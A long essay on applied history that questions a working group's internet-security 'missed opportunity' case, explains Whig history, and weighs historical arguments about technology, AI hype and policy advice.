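The working group's main evidence from the 1970s is a 1976 article in *ACM Computing Surveys*. It counted 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and blamed the difficulty of security on "the complexity and disorganization of most existing operating systems". An operating system is the basic software that runs a single computer, yet the working group cites the article to show that academics were calling for "robust internet security protocols", which is a different subject. This clearly describes the past using a concept it lacked, and it makes the warning seem to anticipate the later disaster much more closely than it did.

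But there is better evidence than the working group used. In April 1967 Willis Ware, a computer engineer at RAND, gave a conference paper on securing computers that many people share from remote terminals. He described how someone might tap a line or pose as another user, and how a programmer might disable the machine's protections. The reviewer ridiculed the claim that researchers had found the weaknesses "decades earlier" on the grounds that two decades before the worm was 1968, when there was no internet. Ware published a year before that. He was writing about shared computers, not a network of networks, but his paper makes the claim less absurd than the reviewer thought.

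Ware then chaired a Defense Department task force, which reported in February 1970. It concluded that with the technology of the time nobody could make a computer secure if people without security clearances could reach it over unprotected lines. The department kept the report classified until 1975, so until then only people with clearances could read it. But the warning could still reach the people planning the ARPANET, the experimental network from which the internet grew, because their office in ARPA, the department's research agency, had also been given the job of setting up the task force.

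Other warnings were more specific. In 1972 James Anderson, a consultant to the US Air Force, described how a program that fails to check where it is copying data can let an attacker overwrite part of the system and take control. The Morris worm exploited this kind of flaw sixteen years later. In December 1973 Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, circulated a memo to ARPANET users complaining that people chose easy-to-guess passwords, and that two high-school students in Los Angeles had obtained the master password to one system. The Morris worm also guessed passwords. Metcalfe's memo is also evidence against the reviewer's suggestion that the security problems of the mid-1970s must have travelled over telephone lines and other networks, because it was about the ARPANET, the direct ancestor of the internet.

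Engineers even knew about worms before Morris released his. In 1971 Bob Thomas wrote a program called Creeper that moved between computers on the ARPANET, and in 1982 researchers at Xerox described how an experimental worm had run out of control overnight and crashed machines around their building. The final California report nevertheless calls Morris's program "the world's first computer worm".

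Fischer's point about Pearl Harbor applies here because the list contains only warnings that turned out to matter. In the same decades people also worried about government databases, dishonest employees and Soviet spies. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted that factory automation would cause so much unemployment that the Great Depression would "look like a picnic", a forecast the reviewer mentions as one that failed. A government that acted on every warning from a distinguished expert would have acted on Wiener's too.

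Ware, Anderson and Metcalfe were also concerned with particular machines and a few thousand users. None of them warned about a public network that would carry the world's banking. Although they knew a good deal about how computers fail, they knew very little about what people would use them for.

### What they could have done

The reviewer is right that the Internet Protocol did not become a standard until 1981, but work on the internet's design was already under way in 1975. In May 1974, Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published their design for linking separate networks, and in 1975 teams in California, Massachusetts and London were testing early versions. The designers were making basic choices in the period the working group had in mind, so it was a good time to try to build security into the internet's foundations.

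Cerf has said that in the mid-1970s he worked with the National Security Agency on a secure version of the internet, but that its cryptography was classified and he could not share it with his colleagues. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not publish the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a key, until late 1976. The obstacle was therefore partly ignorance and partly a secrecy policy that the government could in principle have changed.

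More simply, ARPA could have made basic security a condition of connecting to the ARPANET, since it paid for the network and decided who could join. In *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Lawrence Roberts, who ran the project, heard about Ware's concerns and asked his superiors not to burden the team with a security requirement, comparing it to expecting the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to carry passengers over a long distance. The story rests on later recollection, but if it is accurate, someone raised the possibility at the time and a responsible official turned it down. ARPA could certainly impose technical rules. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department made every computer on the ARPANET switch to the new internet protocols.

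Civilian authorities also existed, and Congress was evidently able to legislate about computers before most people had used one. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into computers and communications in 1966 that asked, among other things, how to protect the privacy of data. In 1971 it chose to leave data processing unregulated. Ware chaired a federal committee on computer records whose 1973 report led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which limits what federal agencies may do with personal information.

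The reviewer's claim about agency is too strong. Several bodies had the power to act, and at least two considered it. The Privacy Act became law partly because it dealt with records that agencies already held, so Congress did not have to guess what computers would become.

### Whether it would have worked

The Morris worm spread through a debugging feature that programmers had left switched on in Sendmail, a mail program, and through a missing length check in a small program that reported who was logged in. It also guessed passwords and took advantage of computers set up to trust one another. These were all weaknesses in the software or settings of individual machines, not in the Internet Protocol.

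Encryption of the kind Cerf wanted would therefore have done little against the worm, which would have passed through an encrypted connection like any other traffic. Encryption would have made it harder to steal passwords by listening in on the network, which became a serious problem in the 1990s. The internet had many security flaws that needed different remedies, but the working group writes as if it had a single flaw that one early decision could have removed.

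A security rule for ARPANET computers in 1975 might have worked for the machines of that time, but most of them were gone by 1988. The Morris worm that year attacked newer computers running versions of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley. Sendmail, one of the flawed programs it exploited, first appeared with Berkeley's Unix in 1983, and the other came a few years later. A rule from 1975 would have helped only if it had created a lasting habit of checking software and somebody had enforced it on thousands of new machines that universities bought for themselves.

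The Defense Department later attempted something like this. In 1983 it published criteria for rating the security of computer systems, which drew on the work of Ware and Anderson and became known as the Orange Book because of the cover's colour. Manufacturers could submit a system for evaluation, and the government promised to favour those that passed. Few passed at the higher levels. Evaluation took years, so a product could be out of date by the time it was certified. In 1990 Digital Equipment, a leading manufacturer, cancelled a nearly finished, highly secure system because it expected too few customers. Expert officials with a large budget and a clear idea of the danger still made only modest progress. This supports the reviewer's pessimism better than the failure of OSI does, because OSI was meant to connect computers, not to protect them.

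The best opportunity to stop the worm came about ten years after the one the working group describes. From 1980 ARPA paid Berkeley to add the internet protocols to Unix, so the Defense Department was funding the software the worm later exploited. By 1985 the department had Anderson's description of the overwriting flaw, Metcalfe's complaint about passwords and Xerox's experience with a runaway worm. It could have paid a few people to check each release for such problems before universities installed it. The flaws were easy to repair once found, and Berkeley programmers sent out fixes within days of the attack.

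Such an inspection would probably have caught the Sendmail feature and might have caught the missing check. It would have slowed the worm and perhaps made it harmless, but it would not have secured the internet. It would also have fallen within the "three or four years at most" that the reviewer allows for anticipatory action. The reviewer gives no evidence for that limit, and Metcalfe's advice about passwords was still sound fifteen years after he gave it.

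The reviewer also relies on some hindsight in saying that "we (wisely and beneficially) opted for an open architecture and free competition" and crediting this choice with the internet's explosive growth. The growth is real, but the engineers of the 1970s were trying to let a few research networks exchange data, and by the reviewer's own account nobody expected a public medium. The designers deserve no credit for foreseeing the internet's commercial success if regulators in 1975 deserve no blame for later crime on it.

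### What changed between the draft and the final report

The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft, and the final report lists the main changes. The revised section of historical cases covers incentives and the division of work between state and federal governments in more detail, and puts more emphasis on building safety into early designs through proactive risk assessment. Neither the list nor the summary of criticisms mentions anachronism, and the group seems to have strengthened the conclusion of the internet case without correcting the history.

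The final version keeps most of what the reviewer quoted from the internet case, including the "missed opportunity to secure the internet", the weaknesses identified "decades earlier in the history of the internet", and the article on operating systems. The final internet section does not include two phrases the reviewer quoted about the worm, "catastrophic event" and "could have been avoided". It calls the worm one of the most consequential early failures of cybersecurity, which is more defensible. The section also acknowledges that AI differs from the internet because developers can test systems in isolation and have more control over how they release them, but it still calls the principle of anticipatory governance "equally applicable".

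The reviewer was unfair on one point, at least judging by the final text. The review treats the warning that waiting for stronger evidence "could leave society unprepared" as the group's own argument, but in the final report it is a quotation from an international scientific report on AI safety. The reviewer also quoted only half of the dilemma the group was describing, leaving out the preceding warning that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary".

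The final report's figures for the cost of the missed opportunity also needed checking. It says that the cost to the United States is "millions of dollars annually", and then that consumers lose between 0.9 and 4.1 per cent of GDP. Even the lower percentage is well over a hundred billion dollars a year. More importantly, the GDP range covers losses from cybercrime in general. Much of that is fraud in which someone persuades a victim to hand over money or a password, which a better protocol in the 1970s would not have prevented.

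The group set itself a higher standard in its section on method, where it says it looked for "specific critical junctures when regulation could have had a counterfactual impact", using sources from the time. For the internet, it names no year in which a decision was open, no official or agency that could have taken it, and no measure that would have changed the result. Looking for these details would have led to the Berkeley software of the mid-1980s, or to Roberts's refusal if Kaplan's story is right, and both are stronger examples than a general opportunity in the 1970s.

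The group's recommendations for AI don't depend on the internet case. The group proposes that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be free to test models, and that developers report serious incidents to the government. These measures would be useful even if nobody can predict which harms will come, so the reviewer's objection to anticipatory governance largely doesn't apply to them. The reviewer also welcomed the proposal on outside testing. The early internet offers a precedent for incident reporting. In November 1988 system administrators had trouble sharing fixes, partly because many had disconnected from the network to escape the worm, and within weeks ARPA had paid for a permanent response centre at Carnegie Mellon University. ARPA could have set one up years earlier without knowing what the first emergency would be. The internet section of the California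 report does not mention the centre.

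## Whig history and the story of technological progress

The reviewer who praised the designers of the internet for its later growth mistook the result of their work for its purpose. Whig historians often make the same mistake.

The Whigs were an English political party that defended the power of Parliament against the Crown. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, Butterfield (1931) used their name for the tendency he saw in historians who sympathised with Protestants and Whigs "to praise revolutions provided they have been successful".

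### How the story goes wrong

A Whig historian starts with something he values in his own time, such as religious liberty, and asks whom to thank for it. To answer, he divides the people of the sixteenth century into friends of progress, such as Martin Luther, and enemies of progress, such as the popes. He quotes the remarks of Luther's that sound modern and leaves out the rest, which makes Luther look ahead of his time. He ends up with a line running from Luther through the Whigs to modern freedom, and he mistakes it for a chain of causes because he forgets that his own choice of evidence produced it.

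Luther was not trying to create a society in which people could believe what they liked. Protestants persecuted too, and in 1553 Calvin's Geneva burned Michael Servetus for heresy. Butterfield thought a historian of the sixteenth century should first explain why people were so ready to persecute. He saw the modern world as the product of a "clash of wills" between Protestants and Catholics, an outcome that neither side wanted and both might have hated.

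Butterfield thought historians slip into whig history when they turn from detailed research to summarising several centuries. He did not think political bias was the main cause. He pointed out that even men who had opposed votes for women for as long as they could were still unable to see the opponents of the 1832 Reform Act, an earlier extension of the vote, as anything but corrupt.

Butterfield hardly separated this habit from presentism in general, but either can occur without the other. A student who condemns David Hume for racism is judging the past by present standards without telling a story of progress. A historian of the steam engine could use only eighteenth-century terms, judge nobody, and still write Whig history by describing only the engines that led to later ones. A history is Whig when the historian uses the outcome to choose who and what to include.

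Taken in full, Butterfield's position would rule out most applied history. He wrote that the historian's work was to "destroy those very analogies which we imagined to exist", which amounts to filling in only the "different" column of Neustadt and May's table. But he conceded that studying the past with reference to the present may in some sense be inescapable. That concession allows for an official who looks for differences as hard as for likenesses.

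### Two cheers from Cronon

The environmental historian William Cronon, then president of the American Historical Association, gave a qualified answer to Butterfield in "Two Cheers for the Whig Interpretation of History", a 2012 column for Perspectives on History. He repeated E. H. Carr's joke that Butterfield had attacked Whig historians for 130 pages but named only one Whig, a politician who was not a historian, and one historian, Lord Acton, who was not a Whig.

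Cronon's main point comes from Butterfield, who admitted that history becomes more Whiggish the more a historian abridges it. Nobody can write history without abridging it, and readers who are not historians reasonably want to know how the present came about. Cronon concludes that some Whiggishness is unavoidable in any history the public will read. Butterfield later wrote *The Origins of Modern Science*, which traces a line from the past to the present, as its title suggests.

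Cronon thinks historians can still avoid the worst faults of Whig history. They can present people on both sides as they understood themselves and include the unexpected turns that kept the outcome from being inevitable. They can also refuse to judge anyone by standards that would seem unfair if later generations applied them to us.

His defence works better for some questions than for others. An explanation of how the internet got its protocols has to concentrate on the ones that were adopted, but an estimate of how often new technologies succeed, or how often their critics are right, has to include the failures as well. Policymakers often ask the second kind of question, and they usually get the answer in a short memo. If Butterfield was right about abridgement, a two-page history for a minister is more likely to be Whiggish than a 600-page book on the same subject.

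### Inventions and the things people use

Histories of technology have a similar problem. David Edgerton, a historian then at Imperial College London, complains in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* (2007) that the standard accounts follow a few highly visible inventions around the time they were new. For the interwar years these are aeroplanes, radio and motor cars, and for the following decades rockets, nuclear power and computers. He wants historians to study the technologies people actually used, which include corrugated iron, asbestos cement and hosepipes.

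Edgerton's best example is the horse. In *Creole technologies and global histories*, he notes that the British army had 25,000 horses before the First World War and 591,000 by the middle of 1917. Only about a third of those on the Western Front were for riding, and most of the others hauled supplies from the railheads to the front. Germany assembled 625,000 horses to invade the Soviet Union in 1941, far more than Napoleon took to Moscow. The railways created work for horses, so horses were not simply left over from an earlier age. In 1924 Britain's largest railway company owned about 10,000 locomotives and as many horses.

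These numbers measure use, not importance. A lorry can carry much more than a horse, and the German army relied on horses partly because it was short of lorries and fuel. But anyone who read only about its tanks would badly misjudge how fast most of its infantry could move.

A history of inventions also leaves out most of the world's population, because poor countries have introduced few of the inventions on the usual lists. And it does not easily account for old technologies that come back into use. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, Cuba lost its supply of tractors and fuel and bred oxen instead. The number of oxen rose from 163,000 in 1990 to 380,000 by the late 1990s, replacing 40,000 tractors.

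Stories about technology's role in past victories may affect decisions today. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, lists such stories among the reasons the American military expects too much of new weapons. He also blames rivalry between the services and programme managers who exaggerate to win funding, so it is hard to know how much difference better history would make.

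Besides the old technologies that Edgerton restores to the story, historians have overlooked technologies that lost to rivals. By the mid-1930s metal was standard for high-performance military aircraft. In *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, Schatzberg (2014) argues that air forces could have used wood much more widely, and that they preferred metal partly because it seemed modern. The usual explanation is that metal was better. Schatzberg describes a few engineers who kept working with wood and new synthetic glues. When aluminium ran short at the start of the Second World War, their work helped to make possible the de Havilland Mosquito, one of the most successful combat aircraft of the war.

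His claim is counterfactual, but it rests on aeroplanes that actually flew. It is easier to accept for Europe than for South-East Asia, where Mosquitoes had serious trouble with their glued joints in the humid heat. It also doesn't show that wood could have competed with metal in the jet age. It does show that metal could win without being the only workable choice, a distinction that is lost when a history leaves out the wooden aircraft.

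### If earlier fears were groundless

Many commentators use the history of technology to calm people who are worried about AI. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tells readers in its subtitle that technology "makes lives better, not worse". Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, finds a recurring pattern from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT, in which people feel wonder, then fear, and then pass laws that protect established companies and suppress experiments. The general argument has three premises:

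1. People feared many earlier technologies.
2. Those fears proved groundless.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. Fears about AI will therefore probably prove groundless too.

The first premise is plainly true. The second is appealing largely because of the examples chosen, which are usually technologies that people still use. When critics are right about a technology, governments may ban it or customers may abandon it, and it then seldom appears in lists of useful inventions that people once feared.

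Leaded petrol is a good example of a technology whose early critics were right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson of Yale and Alice Hamilton of Harvard warned American officials that it would poison the public. The government let sales continue, and the United States did not finish removing it from fuel for ordinary cars until the 1990s. Quillette's *The Fallacy of Techno-Optimism* (2019) cites it along with Freon, the refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. The article's suggestion that lead may also have caused the twentieth-century crime boom is more doubtful, but the damage to children's brains is not in dispute. Almost nobody feared Freon when it was new, and counting false alarms does not measure unexpected harms of this kind.

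This selection can make fears of technology seem mistaken more often than they were. Suppose people feared 100 technologies, of which 70 were harmless and 30 did the harm predicted. If people got rid of 20 of the harmful ones and then forgot them, someone looking back would find 80 technologies, 70 of them harmless. The rate of false alarms would seem to be 88 per cent when it was 70.

Fears can also look groundless because people acted on them. Lifts, one of Dickinson's examples, are very safe today. But Elisha Otis made his name in the 1850s with a brake that stopped a lift from falling when its rope broke, and governments later required inspections. Dickinson could be right that particular laws protect incumbents, but to show that the fear was mistaken, he would need evidence that lifts would have been as safe without the brakes and inspections.

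Schatzberg describes a similar dispute about cars. When Ralph Nader attacked the American car industry in 1965, the industry replied, correctly, that deaths per mile had fallen for decades. But Nader's complaint was that carmakers could use existing research to make cars much safer still. A record of improvement cannot settle that complaint, because it shows how a technology has changed but not what its makers could have done.

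On jobs, optimists have better evidence. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) points out that unemployment did not rise over the twentieth century despite its many inventions. It quotes a commission appointed by Lyndon Johnson, which found that technology "destroys jobs, but not work". This is a serious objection to the claim that machines always cause mass unemployment. But the national rate does not show what happened to the people whose jobs disappeared, or why others eventually shared in the gains. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) discusses the argument by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that living standards improved partly because workers in early industrial societies organised and forced employers and governments to share the gains. If so, a history that credits machines alone leaves out one of the causes, and people who rely on it may expect the gains to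 spread by themselves.

Even deciding whether a fear came true can depend on who won. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) answers that writing extended memory by storing it outside the head, which is how literate people see it. Someone who valued knowing long poems by heart might say that Socrates was right, and that people stopped minding the loss once they no longer needed the skill.

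*Cognitive Commons* nevertheless concludes, sensibly, that a long run of false alarms should make people less confident in the next alarm but can't prove that it is false. The paper also questions the argument's third premise, because earlier tools mostly left reasoning to people, while AI agents may do the reasoning themselves.

The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, imagines scientists who tell the head of an agency that a new technology could do enormous harm to civilians, but cannot say how likely this is. He argues that such uncertainty does not justify leaving the risks of AI for later. Given a reassuring list of past technologies, the agency head would be tempted to infer a low probability of harm from cases like the printing press, and to give it more weight than what the scientists had learned about the new technology.

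Tokson's position also has a problem, because anyone can allege an enormous risk without quantifying it, and no official can act on every such warning. It helps to ask how the harm would happen and what its early signs would be. This is also fairer to critics than comparing them with people who were afraid of lifts. The answer to the false-alarm argument matters most when precautions are cheap, because many would still be worth taking if the chance of serious harm were 12 per cent instead of 30.

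### If earlier hype came to nothing

Sceptics about AI can make the same mistake in reverse. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks use the history of technology bubbles to warn about the harm done by hype over generative AI. They have good reason to distrust companies that call their own products inevitable. But some readers will go further and conclude that AI itself will prove unimportant because so many heavily promoted technologies did.

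Anyone who argues from a list of failed fashions leaves out the technologies that lived up to their advertising and confuses bad investments with useless inventions. British investors lost fortunes in the railway mania of the 1840s, but Britain kept the railways. The dot-com crash of 2000 ruined many internet companies but didn't stop the internet. A fall in AI companies' share prices would therefore be weak evidence about what AI can do. AI has also become far more capable since Widder and Hicks wrote.

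In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) find that believers and sceptics both rely on a theory of history, often without defending it. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams noticed that the world's coal output had been doubling about every ten years, and derived a general law of acceleration from it. He later predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would look like "a straight line to infinity". Coal output has since grown roughly tenfold, whereas continued doubling would have multiplied it by about 4,000.

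The inventor Ray Kurzweil tells a more careful version of this story. He accepts that each technology eventually slows down, but holds that a better one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the merging of human and machine intelligence our "destiny". This is Whig history applied to the whole universe, and it has the usual weakness that anyone who plots only the technologies that took over will always find an unbroken line of progress.

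Kurzweil's long-standing critic Theodore Modis assumes that growth always levels off, as an animal population does when food runs short. In 2005 he fitted a curve of this shape to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his forecast only notional, but the error shows that a sceptic can also wrongly treat a growth curve as a law.

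The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use history more carefully. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread through society slowly and unevenly, as earlier major technologies did, without claiming that it will be unimportant. Their comparison could also be wrong, but researchers can test it by measuring how quickly companies and hospitals change the way they work. This is close to Edgerton's advice to look at how technology is used.

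### How machine learning won

AI has a popular Whig history. In this account, a group of scientists founded the field at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For decades most researchers tried to program computers with explicit rules, while a few believed in machines that learn from data. Those few were right, and their persistence led to today's systems. The account is Whig history because it divides researchers into those who advanced progress and those who obstructed it, and ends with the first group's success.

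Xiaochang Li argues in *History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the rise of data-driven machine learning was "neither natural nor inevitable". She discusses IBM's work on speech recognition in the 1970s, when most researchers in the field were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and pronunciation. IBM's group instead had the computer predict the most likely sequence of words from a large number of examples.

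That method needed far more digital text than almost anyone had. IBM had enough because of the antitrust case that the American government pursued against it from 1969 to 1982. To manage the evidence, IBM filled a warehouse with keypunch operators, who typed more than 100,000 pages of testimony onto punched cards. The speech researchers trained their system on the resulting text, about 100 million words. The episode is a good example of Butterfield's clash of wills, because the government wanted to restrain IBM, IBM wanted to defend itself, and between them they produced a resource for machine learning that neither had been trying to make.

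Li's evidence is stronger on how the statistical approach developed than on whether it would have succeeded anyway. Without the lawsuit, IBM's researchers might have made slower progress or given up. But the web later made digital text abundant, and someone would probably have tried the approach again. Her account of why it succeeded also relies partly on interviews with the researchers who developed it, although they gave much of the credit to IBM's computers and data rather than to their own foresight.

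*An introduction to the history of AI*, which opens a special issue of the journal *BJHS Themes*, questions the story of AI as a series of stages. It dates rule-based reasoning programs from the 1950s to the 1970s, expert systems (databases of "if–then" rules) from the 1960s to the 1980s, and data-driven machine learning from the 1940s onwards. By these dates, machine learning is the oldest of the three approaches rather than a final stage that replaced the others. The introduction also notes that people working in the field wrote many of the early histories of AI, and that many early histories focused on small, elite groups of Western academics.

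The special issue includes people those histories leave out, such as data labellers, content moderators and the miners of minerals used in computer hardware. It also covers Soviet research and government programmes in India and Argentina. Its editors want to replace the search for a single origin with several overlapping histories, many of them concerned with management, which they trace back to the 1500s.

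This is an improvement, but it carries a risk that Butterfield would have recognised. The introduction concludes that AI operates across times and places "as a means to consolidate power". A historian who selects earlier episodes because they resemble present abuses of power can draw a line from colonial administration to ChatGPT as easily as a Whig could draw one from Luther to Parliament. The direction is different, but the historian is still choosing evidence by its relation to the present. To guard against this, historians would need to include cases in which similar methods had other results, such as statistical techniques that helped doctors or exposed discrimination.

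Historians disagree about when AI began. The American Historical Association's *Historical Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a handout for a briefing in a Senate office building, places AI's emergence at Dartmouth in 1956, which the *BJHS Themes* introduction calls an origin myth. The handout adds that scientists with military connections marketed AI to the government, and that AI is "never intelligent". The marketing helps to explain who paid for the research, but evidence about 1956 can't establish that AI is never intelligent, because that claim is about what the systems can do.

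Li's essay raises the same problem. She argues that machine learning is unsuitable for some purposes because it predicts patterns without modelling what produces them. She may be right about some purposes, but the IBM lawsuit is not evidence of that. How a method became dominant, whether by luck or in fair competition, does not show whether it is the best one available or whether it will later prove harmful.

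A Whiggish story can have a true conclusion. Popular histories of vaccination often celebrate a few heroes and treat their opponents as fools, but vaccines did eradicate smallpox. Similarly, showing that historians have told nuclear arms control as a success story does not show that arms control failed. The criticism means only that the selective history doesn't support the conclusion, which then needs other evidence. Trials and disease records provide that evidence for vaccines. The claim that AI will turn out as harmless as the lift would need evidence from tests of AI systems and records of the harm they do.

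## Whether serving policymakers distorts historical work

A historian who tests every analogy and counts the failures along with the successes could still produce distorted work because it is written for policymakers. Critics make three claims about how this happens. The first is that writing for officials narrows the subject to presidents, wars and diplomacy. The second is that wanting to be useful leads historians to bend their evidence. The third is that people who advise governments acquire interests in what they advise on. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

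### What a policy audience leaves out

In early 2024 The Panorama published *Rethinking Applied History*, a series of essays by historians of the early United States. Katrina Ponti, who introduced it, had trained in public policy before history and held a fellowship at the Belfer Center. In *Of Hindsight and Foresight*, she traces applied history's narrow focus to Neustadt and May, who studied earlier presidents and advisers because they wanted to help presidents and their advisers with the problems of the Cold War. Many applied historians still write mainly about the post-war era, and about the presidency, war, diplomacy and grand strategy. Ponti reports that academic historians associate applied history with partisans who cherry-pick the past, and she largely agrees. But she wants to reform the field rather than give it up, by adding social, cultural and racial history, and state and local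 politics.

Ponti doesn't count what applied historians write about. Most of the famous cases, from Munich to the Thucydides Trap, concern war between states, though Neustadt and May used the swine flu affair, and Pat Thane's example for the British network was about boys' schooling. Work on war between states can be accurate and still miss important causes. Someone who studies Vietnam only through the memoranda of Johnson's advisers will learn a lot about how they reasoned, but little about why Vietnamese villagers supported one side or the other.

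The other contributors try to widen the field. One argues that nobody can understand American foreign policy without the history of Protestant missions. Nager (2024), in *The Enduring Relevance of Early American Migration Regulations*, keeps the policy audience but changes the subject to immigration. He works at the Hoover History Lab at Stanford, which offers historical analysis to officials and private investors as well as to scholars and students. In January 2024 he brought together historians of immigration, social scientists and a paediatrician for a workshop that led to a brief for policymakers, which began with the early republic. So officials can be an audience for history that has nothing to do with war. But the workshop still addressed an official's questions: what American immigration policy is, how it got there and where it might be in ten years.

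Other contributors write for audiences other than policymakers. Lurie (2024), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Writing for the Public*, calls herself a presentist historian, which she says is "generally taboo", and mostly writes opinion pieces for news outlets. Jordan Zdinak writes about commemorating a nineteenth-century lynching in Ohio. Both are closer to public history than to applied history. If some of the reformers have to stop writing for policymakers to broaden the subject, that modestly supports the claim that policymakers had narrowed it.

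The same thing may be happening with newer subjects. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution's Applied History Working Group, opens by describing two barely controlled races in AI, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. This is a reasonable way to begin a paper on security, but a labour historian would probably have begun with people whose work AI might change. An official who reads only security papers may come to think of AI mainly as a contest.

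Guldi and Armitage faced a similar complaint about *The History Manifesto*, which urged historians to study longer periods and regain their influence on public decisions. In *On The History Manifesto*, an exchange in the American Historical Review, Deborah Cohen and Peter Mandler (2015) objected that the book was aimed at elites such as politicians and chief executives. They quoted Armitage's remark to a student newspaper about reaching "somebody very powerful on Wall Street", and said that historians had meanwhile been reaching millions of people through classrooms, museums and television. Armitage and Guldi replied that they had also written for "fellow citizens", and that an elite which included activists was an odd one. They added that popular history gives historians far less daily influence on governments than economists have. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether historians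 who seek such influence do worse history.

### A chart that showed the opposite

Cohen and Mandler thought that serving policymakers had made Guldi and Armitage do worse history. In *The History Manifesto* (2014), Guldi and Armitage claimed that between about 1975 and 2005 many if not most professional historians had retreated to studies covering five to fifty years, and had lost their public influence as a result. Their main statistical evidence was the historian Benjamin Schmidt's chart of how many years American history dissertations covered. They said that the average had fallen from about 75 years in 1900 to about 30 by 1975, and had recovered only in the twenty-first century.

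The chart didn't show this. As Cohen and Mandler pointed out, it put the average for 1900 at almost exactly 50 years. By 1975 the average had been rising for over a decade, and since 2000 it had been roughly flat. Schmidt himself had written that dissertations had covered longer and longer periods since about 1965. Cohen and Mandler also collected their own sample of nearly 1,100 books that the American Historical Review had reviewed in eight selected years from 1926 to 2006. The median period these books covered more than doubled between 1966 and 1986, and the share covering five to fifty years fell significantly over the eighty years.

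Armitage and Guldi answered with a much larger sample, which included about 68,000 dissertations and 80,000 journal articles and reviews. They argued that it gave "an alternative chronology but an identical morphology", meaning that the periods historians studied had shrunk and then grown, though at different dates. The figures for dissertations alone show how far the dates moved:

| | Average given in the book | Median given in the reply |
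|---|---|---|
| Early high point | About 75 years in 1900 | As high as 80 years in the 1920s |
| Low point | About 30 years in 1975 | Close to 30 years in the 1960s |
| Recovery | 75 to 100 years, only after 2000 | Rising from the 1970s, about 60 years by the late 1990s, past 80 only in the last few years |

The new data support a long contraction, which Cohen and Mandler had denied, but they contradict the book's account of when and why it happened. By Guldi and Armitage's own figures, the typical dissertation covered about twice as many years at the end of the supposed retreat as in the 1960s. They had linked the retreat to changes around 1968, which cannot have caused a decline that was already over or nearly over by then.

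The reply also weakens the supposed link between studying long periods and having public influence. In its count of mentions in the *New York Times*, historians were ahead of economists until the mid-1960s. Historians therefore kept their lead while their dissertations were covering shorter and shorter periods, and lost it shortly before those periods began to lengthen. Armitage and Guldi concede that the count probably reflects economists' success more than any failure by historians.

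All these numbers are rough. According to the journal's introduction to the exchange, Fernand Braudel's book on the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II, the classic example of long-term history, would count as a study of only 71 years if it were measured by the lifespan of the king in its title.

Cohen and Mandler went further and said that Guldi and Armitage "needed to invent a crisis" so that they could offer long-term history as the cure. The misreading is plain. Its motive is harder to establish, but there are signs that it was more than a slip. When the historian Danny Loss questioned the chart on Twitter, Guldi and Armitage (2015) thanked him on the book's blog and in November 2014 replaced the chart with a version showing the scattered data points as well as the averages. They still described the new chart as showing "the shortening of time scales in dissertations". Their later reply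 to Cohen and Mandler ends by quoting Mandler's own view that a historian's highest responsibility is "to remember the long term". The footnote shows that Mandler was telling historians not to lend their authority to politicians and lobbyists for short-term campaigns, so he was defending the integrity of the craft rather than recommending books about long periods.

Scholars with no interest in policy also misread charts and then defend their misreadings, so this one case suggests but does not prove that the wish to be useful distorts history. The error was still convenient, because there would have been much less need for a manifesto if historians had not retreated.

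The corrections also caused a dispute. In February 2015 the authors changed ten lines of text and five footnotes in the online edition without announcing a revised edition. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Historians Attack the Data and the Ethics of Colleagues' Manifesto* reported that some critics questioned the authors' ethics, and the authors protested that the headline was misleading. At the end of March, Cambridge University Press posted the original and revised editions side by side with a full list of changes.

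Guldi and Armitage could still be right that governments need long-term history, regardless of what happened to dissertations. Cohen and Mandler replied that the book contained no recent example of a longer study proving more useful to policy. Their own best example concerned events that lasted a few days in 1995. A Dutch government fell in 2002 after a team of historians reported on the army's conduct during the massacre at Srebrenica. Armitage and Guldi cited the Waitangi Tribunal in New Zealand, where much longer histories have influenced the handling of Māori claims. The period studied should depend on the question, as both sides at times admit.

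Historians can also mislead a government without distorting any evidence, if officials choose the ones who already agree with them. On their blog, Guldi and Armitage suggest that the invasion of Iraq might have gone differently had historians been involved. They then repeat a friend's remark that officials do consult historians of the Middle East, but pick them for their hawkish opinions. This is only an anecdote, but if it is right, inviting more historians into government would have done little to prevent the war.

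### Advisers with something to gain

The best-documented case of advisers with a stake in their own advice comes from the Cold War. In *Strange Stability*, the historian of science Benjamin Wilson (2025) studied the American experts who created the field of arms control. Their central idea was strategic stability, a condition in which neither side would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. Each side could achieve it by putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines, so that enough would survive an attack to retaliate. In the usual story, independent scientists developed this idea and used it to restrain the military and its suppliers.

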